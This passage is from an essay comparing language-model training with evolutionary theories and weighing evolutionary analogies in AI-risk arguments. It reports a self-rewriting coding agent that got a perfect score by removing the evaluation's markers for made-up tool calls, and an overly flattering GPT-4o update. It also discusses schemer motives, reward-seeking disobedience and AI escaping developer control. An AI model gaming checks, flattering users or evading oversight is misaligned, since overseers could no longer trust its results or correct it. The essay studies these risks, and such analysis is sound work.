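Benito and colleagues also ran all three versions on standard graph problems. One was to find the largest set of nodes with no connections between them. On one set of large random graphs, the Baldwinian version found 42.1 nodes on average, the Lamarckian 37.8 and the version without learning 30.7. On a second problem, splitting a graph in two, the learning versions nearly tied. Every run had the same 40,000 evaluations, but these didn't count the local search, so the comparison favors the learning versions, especially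 the Baldwinian one, which was the slowest to run. The Baldwinian populations also stayed more varied than the Lamarckian ones. Copying improved solutions into the population reduces variety, much as thorough imitation of filtered responses does in a language model.

### Training the discovery into the weights

Expert iteration is the standard example of a Lamarckian reading of AI training. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, trains its network on the results of its own tree search, so each search starts from a network that already contains some of what the last one found. STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning similarly train a model on its own written reasoning.

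Some developers go further and train a model to give the answer without the reasoning. In 2024 Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a task that asks for the last letters of given words, joined together. The model got 30% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it rephrased the question first. They collected answers produced by the longer method, kept those on which repeated attempts agreed, and trained the model to give them directly. Its accuracy without rephrasing rose to 98%, well above the longer method's 44.5%, presumably because the filter removed many mistakes. The same approach failed on mathematics problems that needed a chain of reasoning. So one round of training can teach a model to answer directly where it previously needed intermediate steps, but this doesn't work for every skill.

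Hinton and Nowlan argued that this kind of inheritance would be hard for organisms even if nature had a channel for it. Writing a learned skill into the genes would require working out which genetic changes produce that skill, which means inverting the whole process of development and learning. For small changes, backpropagation solves the corresponding problem in a network.

Lamarck's first law, that use strengthens an organ and disuse weakens it, fits training less well than his second, that acquired changes are inherited. If the developer rewarded every response equally, the average gradient would be zero, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. On average, then, a habit grows stronger because it earned more reward than the alternatives and not through practice alone, though any particular batch causes some random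 drift.

### Training the ability to discover

On the Baldwinian reading, a reward for the outcome favours weights that search well, whatever the search finds. Every rollout starts from the prompt alone, so anything the model worked out in an earlier rollout is lost unless the update stored it in the weights.

Fernando and colleagues built a clean example of this. In each simulated life, a small network took five gradient steps to fit a wave of random height and phase from ten points. Its fitness was its error on ten other points, averaged over 25 waves. Offspring inherited the parent's starting weights, never the trained ones. A network that couldn't learn could at best produce the average wave, so evolution had to find starting weights from which a few steps were enough to fit any of the waves. The results were comparable to those of MAML, a method that finds such starting weights with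 gradients, although MAML needed less data in simple cases.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) measured how much evolution speeds up learning. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes through the training data to reach a set standard. After 4,000 generations of evolution, which passed on no learned weights, a network needed 148. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) evolves one layer of a network and trains another with reinforcement, but cautions that this division doesn't by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

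The evidence from language models is less direct. *Neural Thickets* likens pretraining to the Baldwin effect because pretraining moves the weights into a region where specialists for many tasks are a short step away. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared pairs of model copies that had trained on the same answers, in the same order, with the same number of rewards. The rewards depended on the model's answers for only one copy in each pair. When both copies then learned a new three-step task, that copy gained more in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.67 percentage points. Rewards that depend on a model's answers can therefore make it easier to train later. But nobody selected these copies for how fast they learned, and they learned through further weight updates, whereas the Baldwinian reading of reasoning models concerns what happens within one context.

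Whether a model stores answers or works them out may depend on how much its tasks change. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), small networks were trained on simple tasks with curves and handwritten characters, which they could solve either way. They ended up storing the solution in their weights when the task was stable, and using the information in the prompt when that information was reliable. If language models behave similarly, a developer who repeats the same few hundred problems should expect more stored answers than one who keeps supplying new ones. This matches Maynard Smith's second stage, in which learned skills become innate in a constant environment.

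### What counts as a lifetime

These readings treat one rollout as a lifetime. The weights stay fixed during the rollout, as an organism's genes do during its life, and change only afterwards. A lifetime could also be the whole training run, in which case rollouts are the experiences of a single individual, and inheritance begins only when a developer makes a successor. If the successor starts from the trained weights, the inheritance is Lamarckian. Fernando and colleagues also describe Population Based Training as Lamarckian; in it, weaker models copy the trained weights of stronger ones. If the developer starts again from random weights and keeps only the settings that worked, such as the learning rate, the inheritance is Baldwinian. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) points out that slow and fast learning are often nested in this way, so a single project can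 be Lamarckian on one timescale and Baldwinian on another.

If we treat a rollout as the lifetime, evolution strategies are the clearest Baldwinian method for language models, because the update doesn't use the text of the reasoning. A perturbed copy that reached the same answers by completely different reasoning would lead to the same update, whereas in a policy-gradient method the different reasoning would change the gradient.

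### Whether filtering makes it Darwinian

Whether rejection sampling is ordinary Darwinian selection depends on what counts as an individual. If the individuals are responses, it is, because it only generates variants and keeps the good ones. A response doesn't learn anything after the model has written it, and the grader scores the same text that training then copies, as in the first row of the table. If the individuals are sets of weights, a response is something they produced during their lifetime, and training passes it on, as in the last row.

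Filtering doesn't determine whether training is Lamarckian or Baldwinian, because it is part of how a discovery is made, not whether it is inherited. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms also learned by random trial and kept what worked. If the simulation had then copied the successful settings into their genes, it would have been Lamarckian, even though the search was random.

### What the gradient stores

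Reinforcement fine-tuning usually rewards only the final answer, which sounds Baldwinian, but the update acts on the reasoning too. If a response consists of reasoning $z$ followed by an answer $a$, the gradient of its log-probability has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, a|x) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z|x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|x, z)$$

The first part makes this reasoning more likely, and the second makes the answer more likely after this reasoning. Neither is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a|x)$ for an immediate answer, which Yu and colleagues trained the model to give. Ordinary reinforcement therefore trains the model to reach an answer through reasoning, and improves its ability to answer without that reasoning only as a side effect.

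Suppose the model solves 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so 408". The update makes it more likely to split 24 into 20 and 4, and to write 68 after "17 × 4 =". The habit of splitting numbers will help with 18 × 23, but the fact that 17 × 4 = 68 won't. Over ten thousand different multiplications, thousands of updates strengthen the habit, while only a few strengthen any single fact. The model then becomes much better at searching, while its weights store relatively few particular discoveries. Training can thus use a Lamarckian mechanism at every step and still produce the result that the Baldwinian reading predicts.

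Gandhi and colleagues found that example solutions with wrong final answers prepared a model for reinforcement as well as correct ones did, which suggests that the habits can matter more than the discoveries. A more direct test would be to train a model with reasoning, then test it with and without reasoning on both its training problems and new ones of the same difficulty. The model has stored discoveries if its immediate answers improve only on the training problems, and has learned to search if it improves on new problems but only when it can reason first.

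Because the gradient acts on the content, the model can inherit mistakes too. Suppose it states a false fact halfway through its reasoning, never uses it, and still reaches the right answer. In a Baldwinian process, the false statement would disappear at the end of the rollout. A policy-gradient update makes the statement more likely, as it does any irrelevant phrase in a successful response. A small sample may not contain enough failures with the same mistake to cancel the effect. Developers can exclude parts of a rollout from the update. If they leave out the text that a search tool returned, the model learns how to look things up without directly learning to reproduce what it found.

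### How fast each mode adapts

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of inherited learning with that of selection alone. In its model, each individual chooses between two actions, and in each generation the same action succeeds for everyone. Individuals who chose that action have offspring, and the rest have none. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share $p$ of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all choose the action more likely to succeed dies out the first time that action fails. If a share $f$ choose the first action instead, the lineage loses long-run growth equal to the KL divergence between the distributions $(p, 1-p)$ and $(f, 1-f)$, which Lo and Zhao call its regret.

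They then let $p$ change permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the new optimal way, and everyone else still has the old behaviour. The three versions of the model differ in how the old lineage can change:

- In the Darwinian version, its behaviour stays fixed, and the population adapts only as the better lineage takes over.
- In the Lamarckian version, it closes a fraction $\lambda$ of its remaining distance from the optimum each generation. This fraction combines learning and transmission, so if learning closes half the gap and offspring keep a fifth of that, $\lambda$ is 0.1.
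- In the version they call agent-directed, it first tries out $n$ variants, each of which closes a random part of the gap up to a limit $\rho$. An evaluator picks the best one, and learning then continues from there.

Lo and Zhao prove that regret eventually shrinks exponentially in all three versions, at the rates

$$\kappa_D = 2\Delta, \qquad \kappa_L = -2\log(1-\lambda), \qquad \kappa_A = \kappa_L + 2G_n(\rho)$$

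where $\Delta$ is the growth advantage of the better lineage at the start and $G_n(\rho)$ is the average gain from the best of $n$ variants. Lamarckian evolution is therefore faster in the long run than Darwinian evolution if $\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$. In this example, $\Delta$ is 0.081 and the threshold is 0.078. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a single variant, regret fell to 1% of its initial value after an average of 145 generations in the Darwinian version, 22 in the Lamarckian and 6.2 in the agent-directed one. Ten variants brought the last figure down to 3.9.

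With $\lambda$ at only 0.01, the Lamarckian version took 223 generations, longer than selection alone. Learning makes the old lineage more like the better one, which leaves selection less difference to act on, and learning this slow doesn't make up for the weaker selection.

The advantage of the agent-directed version follows almost directly from the assumptions, because learning always moves every variant towards the optimum. Learning also carries no penalty in the comparison of speeds. In Thomsen and Rasmussen's simulation, learning used up resources. In a constant environment, Lamarckian evolution did best when learning used few resources and Darwinian evolution did best when it used many, with Baldwinian evolution in between. Lo and Zhao don't include a Baldwinian version, so their ranking can't show whether inheriting discoveries is better than inheriting only the ability to make them.

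Lo and Zhao's last theorem covers an evaluator with the wrong target. If search and learning both aim at $\tilde p$ instead of the true optimum, the lineage approaches $\tilde p$ just as fast as it would have approached the optimum, and more variants only speed this up. Suppose the true optimum is 0.6 and the target is 0.8. As the lineage moves up from 0.4, its true regret falls from 0.081 to almost zero near 0.6 and then rises to 0.105, which is worse than where it started, even though its score from the evaluator improves throughout. As a practical case, they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool calls.

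In the model, the population as a whole still recovers, because the lineage with the right behaviour eventually outgrows the one that followed the evaluator. That lineage needs about 90 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population when the target is 0.8, and about 1,700 when the target is 0.65, because selection is weaker when the error is smaller. This correction requires a second lineage that kept the right behaviour and a test by real outcomes that the evaluator can't influence, and a developer who trains one set of weights against one grader has neither.

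## One lineage of weights against a population of organisms

Natural selection can replace a failing lineage only if a better one exists alongside it. Whether a training run can do the same depends on what, if anything, reproduces in it. The candidates are the rollouts in a batch, the successive versions of the weights, and the rival models a developer trains.

### Tests for a Darwinian population

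Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes reproduction as the production of a new individual, caused mainly by specific existing individuals of broadly the same kind. He doesn't require the parent to supply any material, because a cell infected by a retrovirus such as HIV builds the new virus particles from its own supplies. Nor does he require the offspring to be genetically new, since otherwise bacteria that divide without mutating wouldn't count as reproducing. Genes and viruses can't copy themselves without a cell's machinery, and Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, calls them scaffolded reproducers. A rollout therefore isn't disqualified as a reproducer just because an algorithm has to copy it.

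Populations that reproduce can still differ in how Darwinian they are. O’Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists the scales on which he places them:

- how closely offspring resemble their parents
- how much variation there is
- how strongly members compete
- whether similar members have similar fitness
- whether fitness depends on a member's own features or on accidents such as lightning

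Paradigm cases can evolve new and useful structures, while marginal cases only partly resemble natural selection. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that competition over reproduction is a core feature of the paradigm cases.

Rollouts rank high on several of these scales. They vary, and a fixed grader scores each one on its own text. They also compete more strictly than most organisms do. Bacteria in a fresh dish can all multiply for a while, but the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so one response can become more likely only if others become less likely.

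The scale for whether similar members have similar fitness is harder to apply. Rewording a solution usually leaves its reward unchanged, while changing one digit of the answer can drop the reward from 1 to 0. O'Connor raises this kind of problem as an objection to the scales. A population whose fitness is flat in half of the cases and erratic in the other half could get the same average score as one whose fitness is moderately smooth throughout, although the two would evolve differently.

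The main weakness in treating rollouts as a population is parentage. A virus particle destroyed before it infects a cell will have no descendants, but removing one rollout from a batch of 1,024 leaves the next batch almost the same, because the other 1,023 and all of pretraining also shaped the weights. Borgstede's degrees of parentage allow for this, but Godfrey-Smith's definition requires specific parents. A rollout comes closest to being a specific parent if it is the only success on a prompt and the model then imitates it thoroughly. Rollouts are therefore a marginal population under small on-policy steps and a somewhat better one under RAFT or ReST.

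Successive weight settings more clearly fail to form a population like one of organisms. Each update turns one setting into exactly one other, much as metamorphosis turns a caterpillar into a butterfly. Godfrey-Smith points out that metamorphosis allows replacement but never multiplication. Without multiplication, members can differ in fitness only if some leave no successor, so the population has to keep shrinking, which a run with one member can't do without ending.

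A developer's rival models do multiply, since one base model can be the starting point for many fine-tuned models. Some of these become the basis for later models, while others have no successors. Copying is exact, so heredity is strong. But a developer compares only a few models over a few generations, and its choice may depend on cost or timing as much as on the models themselves. The models are therefore a real but minimal Darwinian population. If the developer trains the next model from random weights, that model doesn't inherit any weights from the earlier ones.

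Open models form a much larger population. Developers have published thousands of fine-tuned descendants of models such as Llama and Qwen, and some of those have descendants of their own.

### No rival lineages

A single fine-tuning run can't split into two species, which matters for the claim that selection with small mutations amounts to gradient descent. Critics of that claim argue that a population spread over even a tiny region of weight space would soon break into separate groups and then resemble many gradient-descent runs instead of one.

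Saddle points show how this could happen. Suppose the reward is flat at some point but rises in both directions along one weight, and each member of the population moves away from that point at a rate equal to its distance from it. Two members that start 0.001 from the point on opposite sides will each be one unit from it after 6.9 units of time, while a single run can only go one way.

Defenders reply that their model assumes genes mix freely, which keeps the population together. They add that speciation is one of the ways natural evolution differs from gradient descent, so a model without speciation should match gradient descent better. Mixing tends to produce offspring that lie between their parents, but near a saddle those offspring are the least fit, so selection works against the mixing. The defenders' reply therefore depends heavily on the assumption of free mixing, since an asexual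 population would look more like a collection of training runs.

One network can still hold two solutions by using one in some responses and the other in the rest. It keeps both only as long as training doesn't eliminate one.

### Improvements that arise separately

In an asexual population, useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete with each other, which biologists call clonal interference. Suppose mutation A raises its carriers' growth rate by 5% per generation and mutation B by 4%, and each starts in a separate 1% of the population. B's share climbs to about 20% after 120 generations, while A displaces the unmutated majority. Then A starts to displace B as well, and by generation 500 B's share is below 1%. The population loses B, despite its benefit, because B's carriers lack A. It can have both mutations only if B arises again among the carriers of A. Sexual reproduction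 avoids this problem by combining A and B in the same offspring.

A training run has no second genome to recombine with, but it also has less need of one. Suppose one rollout succeeds because it checks its arithmetic, and another, on a different prompt, succeeds because it converts the units first. If both have an advantage of 1 and their gradients are $g_1$ and $g_2$, then by the inner product formula the log-probability of the first response changes by about

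$$\eta\big(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \langle g_1, g_2\rangle\big)$$

If the two responses' gradients are at right angles, each response gains as much as it would have alone, and both habits enter the same weights in one step. If both gradients have length 1 and their inner product is −0.5, each response still gets half of its gain. A response loses probability only if the other gradient points partly against its own and is longer. If the second gradient had length 3 and the inner product were −1.5, the first response would change by −0.5 instead of the +1 it would have gained alone.

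Two methods for the same prompt still compete for probability, but a model can improve at arithmetic and at handling units at the same time. In a clone of bacteria, one improvement would have to finish spreading before the other could.

### Failed runs and saved checkpoints

When one natural lineage deteriorates, others can take its place, but a training run can fall back only on the checkpoints that the developer saved. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such replacement. Eight separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model were trained on logic puzzles, with settings that looked plausible but made the updates too aggressive. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped substantially and never recovered.

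A checkpoint is a weaker backup than a living lineage because it doesn't adapt in storage and helps only if somebody notices the failure and restores it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, then restored an earlier version within days. In a population of organisms, a rival lineage can displace a worse one by reproducing more, without anyone deciding to make the switch.

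### Conflict between parts

Genes in the same organism can reach the next generation by different routes, so some can spread at the others' expense. Normally, each version of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. The t haplotype, a cluster of linked genes in mice, harms sperm that lack it, so more than half of a male carrier's offspring inherit it. It spreads even though it also makes sperm swim worse.

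Nothing like this can happen within an ordinary training run. Copying a model copies all its weights together, so no part of the network can end up in more copies than the rest. A part that the gradient rarely changes may persist for a long time, but it doesn't multiply. Godfrey-Smith describes how animal bodies limit selection among their cells. Each body grows from a single cell, so its cells are genetically similar, and only the germ line contributes to the next generation. A network needs no such controls because its weights don't reproduce separately.

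Conflict becomes possible if people pass on parts of a model separately. Developers often share adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model. An adapter could spread because it improves one skill, even though it damages the model's other skills. This is a loose parallel to genetic conflict, because an adapter is easier to remove than a gene.

### Population-based training

Some training methods maintain a population of weights. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of them. Many networks train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). In one version, a network whose recent rewards put it in the bottom fifth copies the weights and settings of a random network from the top fifth. The program then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8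 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training continues. The program applies these random changes only to the settings, never directly to the weights.

With 40 networks learning to navigate and play in three-dimensional environments, this raised the best network's average score to 106% of human performance, from 93% when the same number of networks trained on random settings. Part of the benefit came from luck, because when one network happened to find something useful while exploring, copying soon gave it to the others. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity.

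The method also selects on current scores, so it favours networks that lower the learning rate early for a quick gain, even if they end up worse. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-made schedules often keep the rate high for much of the training and lower it late. This bias doesn't always matter much, since Jaderberg and colleagues' population slightly beat a carefully tuned schedule on English-to-German translation.

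Xu and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement fine-tuning, where it had seen little use. The program compares the score of each of eight models with the others' scores after the same amount of computing time. If a model is in the bottom quarter and slightly behind the best, the program changes only its settings. If it is far behind, the program replaces its weights with a donor's, picks each setting from the model or the donor with equal probability, and then mutates the settings. Only the settings are therefore recombined. The donors can include up to ten earlier checkpoints, so the program can use the reserve without human intervention.

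The table shows accuracy on the puzzles, in percent, over the last fifth of training. "Chosen model" means the one with the highest score on separate validation problems.

| Method | Tuned settings, average of 8 | Tuned settings, chosen model | Poor settings, average of 8 | Poor settings, chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Copying, no mutation | 77.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
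| Copying and mutation | 77.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

With poor initial settings, copying alone prevented most of the damage, and mutation added another six points. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the method's gains come only from finding better settings. On a different set of tasks, they combined the population's final settings into one fixed configuration and used it from the start to train eight new models. These did better than the original separate runs but worse than the population. They conclude that passing on trained weights matters too, although a fixed configuration also loses any benefit the population got from changing its settings during training.

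### Choosing among checkpoints

The same table covers the simplest kind of selection among models, in which a developer trains several and keeps only the best. The weights vary with the random seed and, within each run, with when the developer saved them. The developer selects on validation scores, user tests or cost, then copies the winner onto servers or uses it to start the next round of training.

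With tuned settings, choosing the best of eight separate runs gave 78.0%, 2.6 points above their average and practically the same as the best model from the population. Repeated copying improved the weaker members but hardly improved the model a developer would release. With poor settings, all eight runs had failed by the end, so choosing the best one recovered only five points. Choosing earlier checkpoints would probably have helped, since accuracy had been higher earlier in training.

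Selecting a model once, at the end, is the culling that Godfrey-Smith distinguishes from full natural selection. It goes beyond culling only when the chosen model has descendants that vary in turn.

### League training

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in a league of competing networks. The main players practised mostly against themselves and against copies of players saved in the league as fixed opponents, and they more often faced opponents that tended to beat them. Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses and periodically restarted from weights trained to imitate human games. The weights varied because the players had different opponents and goals, while selection applied mostly to the choice of opponents. In 2019 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

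Unlike most natural populations, a league keeps its defeated strategies. In a game where strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, playing old opponents keeps a player from forgetting how to beat them. For language models, Xu and colleagues cite PopuLoRA (2026), in which a population of teachers and a population of students evolve together on reasoning problems.

### Merging models

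Developers can also combine separately trained models by averaging their weights. In 2024, Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to merge a Japanese language model with two mathematics models. The algorithm varied how much each parent's weights contributed to different parts of the network and selected mixtures by their scores on test questions. The merged model solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, compared with 30% for the best parent.

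Averaging the weights of separately trained models is the closest thing to recombination between training runs, and it can bring together improvements that would otherwise stay in rival lineages. But averaging blends the parents, whereas a child inherits a particular version of a gene from one parent or the other, so variation survives for later generations. If every offspring were the average of two random parents, the population's variance would halve each generation. This loss of variation was a serious objection to Darwin's theory before biologists understood inheritance. Merges that take whole layers from different parents are more like biological recombination.

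Merging usually requires a common ancestor as well. The three parent models that Akiba and colleagues merged all came from the same base model. Suppose two networks trained from different random starts each have one unit that responds to verbs and one that responds to nouns, but the positions of these units are swapped. Averaging the networks' weights gives two units that each respond weakly to both verbs and nouns. Such networks resemble separate species in that each works well but their offspring may not.

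### Populations of programs

In some systems, the population consists of programs written by a language model whose weights stay fixed. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, prompts a language model to modify existing programs. An automatic evaluator runs the new versions, and a database stores promising ones for later prompts. The code varies, its measured performance determines which versions survive, and the model copies most of the old code into each new version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

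The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies this to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. An agent rewrites its own code to produce an offspring, which attempts a set of programming tasks. The system picks parents from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. It keeps functional agents even if they score worse than their parents, because a weak agent may have a strong descendant. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%.

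These programs meet Godfrey-Smith's tests much better than rollouts in fine-tuning do. Each has identifiable parents, can have many offspring and passes on most of its text. They are scaffolded reproducers, because they rely on the language model to reproduce, as viruses rely on cells.

Research by large groups of agents may produce populations in a looser sense. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, roughly 10,000 agents worked simultaneously, sharing intermediate findings and building on promising ones. They reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours. In such a search, a partial result that many agents adopt has traceable descendants and draws the agents' limited attention away from other results, even if nobody updates any weights.

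## What the comparison can support in arguments about AI risk

Some writers on AI risk take human evolution as a warning that training will produce goals nobody intended. Others think it is irrelevant to AI, and a few find it reassuring. Their arguments rely on different features of natural selection, and reinforcement fine-tuning shares only some of those features.

### Humans as a warning

The warning runs roughly as follows:

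1. Natural selection favoured genes according to how many copies of themselves they left.
2. It produced humans, who mostly pursue other things, such as sweet food, sex and status, and who use contraception.
3. Reinforcement fine-tuning favours whatever earns a high reward.
4. So it may produce models that earn high rewards in training but pursue something other than what the developer rewarded.

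Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's overall claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. One of its examples is ice cream, which didn't exist when humans evolved a taste for sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to end up with preferences at least as strange, whatever developers train them to prefer. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that the book barely justifies this expectation.

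It is hard to dispute the much weaker conclusion that selecting for success at something doesn't necessarily produce a creature that wants it. According to a comment in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, the comparison was originally meant to show only this. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* makes the same point without biology, arguing that a model trained on a reward function needn't have the goal of maximising it. This follows because the grader scores the response, so two motives that lead to the same response earn the same reward. The argument doesn't require fine-tuning to resemble natural selection, and it would also hold for a model that learned by imitation.

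The book's stronger conclusion needs more premises. Its defenders argue that unintended preferences are hard to spot and hard to correct, and that some appear only once an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. Critics answer that developers can test a model in a wide range of situations, shape its behaviour in detail and partly inspect its network, none of which evolution could do. Human history provides very little evidence about who is right, because nobody was trying to spot or correct anything while humans evolved.

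Unintended preferences also needn't be dangerous in themselves. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares them with hunger. Selection made humans care a lot about food, but today most hunger takes few resources to satisfy. On this view, the danger arises when an AI's best way to get what it wants is to escape its developers' control, so before that happens, developers should satisfy the preferences that require few resources.

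### Pope's case against the analogy

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable will stop working. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

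Pope attributes the rapid growth of human knowledge to culture easing a bottleneck. Genes build a brain that learns for a lifetime, but death erases what it learned. At two updates per second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times as fast as it had through evolution. AI training has no comparable bottleneck to ease, because developers put most of their computing power into one large run that changes the network directly. To recreate the human case, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

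Pope treats human goals in the same way. A modern person is a new brain that learned its values in the modern environment, not an ancestral human who has moved there. The difference between our ancestors and us is therefore a difference between two training runs, and doesn't show what happens when one trained system meets new inputs. Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism and it doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress at all. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers have nothing to learn from it.

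The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this quite a leap. His *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since it discards any case whose mechanism we understand but can't apply directly to the new one. He also argues that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and people mostly tried to spread their genes, it would be crazy not to change our expectations about AI at all, so the actual history must be evidence too.

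Another critic denies that we understand the mechanism. Animals already pass on some of what they learn through teaching and imitation. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the animal acts and when it watches the same action, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. If our ancestors could already pass on what they learned, the decisive event may have been a discovery, such as symbolic language. The critic imagines a world in which repeating the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Our ancestors could always have transmitted 128 bits, but someone had to discover the right ones first. A similar jump could also happen in AI. One reply is that without symbolic language, imitation and the other channels carry little general knowledge about the world.

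Pope had written that the bottleneck leaves nothing else to explain. In a later rejoinder he put this in terms of probabilities. Human history supports the existence of general causes of sharp left turns only if it would have been less likely without them, and he thinks the bottleneck made it almost certain either way. Suppose we start with a 20% belief in such general causes, and they would have made the human case certain. If the bottleneck alone would also have made it certain, the belief stays at 20%. If we think the human case had only a 50% chance without general causes, the belief rises to

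$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 33\%$$

This framing answers Mowshowitz's objection about standards because it doesn't automatically dismiss cases we understand. Critics who think we don't understand the rise of culture can still object, but they should make a modest update.

Pope's central premise is correct for reinforcement fine-tuning, because training can store part of what the model worked out in a rollout. But something like his bottleneck exists after training, because a deployed model usually loses what it worked out in a conversation unless somebody saves it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) expects AI motivations to keep evolving during deployment, particularly if AIs get better memory and better ways to communicate with each other, and compares this with the large part that culture plays in human motives. Pope's argument about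 training gives little reason to expect such changes to be small.

The weaker warning also applies when training updates the model directly. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, training acted on the same weights that produced the answers, with no genome or separate learner, and the model still learned something the reward didn't specify.

### Models that don't "get" reward

Some AI safety researchers argue that reward selects among possible models, and that we shouldn't assume the selected model wants reward. They reject the natural comparison with a dog that enjoys a biscuit and then wants another, because a model doesn't "get" its reward. They suggest imagining someone who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds those that do and kills the rest. Eventually all the dogs sit on command, although none ever received a biscuit.

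This is partly right as a description of the policy gradient. The algorithm applies the reward as a multiplier after the response is complete, and the reward isn't an input to the network. But a model can still learn about its grader from a prompt or from its training text. If that knowledge leads to responses that score better, training will strengthen the tendency to use it. So the argument shows only that training with reward doesn't automatically make a model want reward.

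The breeding comparison also leaves out the gradient. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the response, whereas a breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain makes it sit. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who studies one dog's brain and adjusts it until the dog sits.

Gradient descent doesn't pick evenly from all the models that would score well. It starts from one set of weights and reaches solutions near its path. Suppose a coding model could write a certain function because the user asked for it or because the tests check for it. Its score for writing the function is $au + bv$, where $u$ and $v$ measure how strongly the network represents these two reasons, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that start at zero. In training both reasons are always present, with $u = 1$ and $v = 3$. A score of 4 gives a 98% probability of writing the function, and infinitely many pairs of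 weights produce that score, including $a = 4$, $b = 0$, which would make the model respond only to the user's request.

The gradient is proportional to $(1, 3)$, so training instead reaches $a = 0.4$, $b = 1.2$. The model then writes the function 97% of the time if only the tests call for it, and 60% of the time if only the user does. With neither reason, it would do so 50% of the time. Training rewarded both reasons equally, but the one that the network already represented three times as strongly ended up with nine times the influence on the score. Nobody could have predicted this by considering only which models earn high reward.

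*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) restates the selection view in a way that allows for some of this. Its units are "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence what the model does, and training selects a pattern if the behaviour it causes makes the pattern more influential. The essay finds that three kinds of motivation would do best by this test:

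- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or some other close cause of their own continued influence.
- Schemers want something in the long term, and do well in training so that they will have the power to get it.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together score well on the training tasks.

All three could behave identically in training but very differently once deployed. The developer may have intended none of them. If a model can sometimes gain reward by disobeying an instruction, a model that always obeys gets less reward than it could.

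The essay compares selection to Bayesian updating and doesn't claim that the highest-scoring motive wins. In this comparison, reward is the evidence, and the prior includes the habits learned in pretraining and a possible preference for simple solutions. This resembles ideal filtering, which follows Bayes' rule exactly. Under the ordinary gradient, though, when a model chooses from a short list of behaviours, the more common of two equally good ones becomes more common relative to the other. If motives work the same way, the starting model should matter even more than the Bayesian comparison suggests.

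It also acknowledges that the outcome of training may depend heavily on the path training takes. An AI that gets caught trying a trick early on may never try the subtler version that would have earned a high reward. A list of the best-scoring motives would then be of little use as a forecast. The 2026 follow-up adds that the theoretical model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on an AI's motives.

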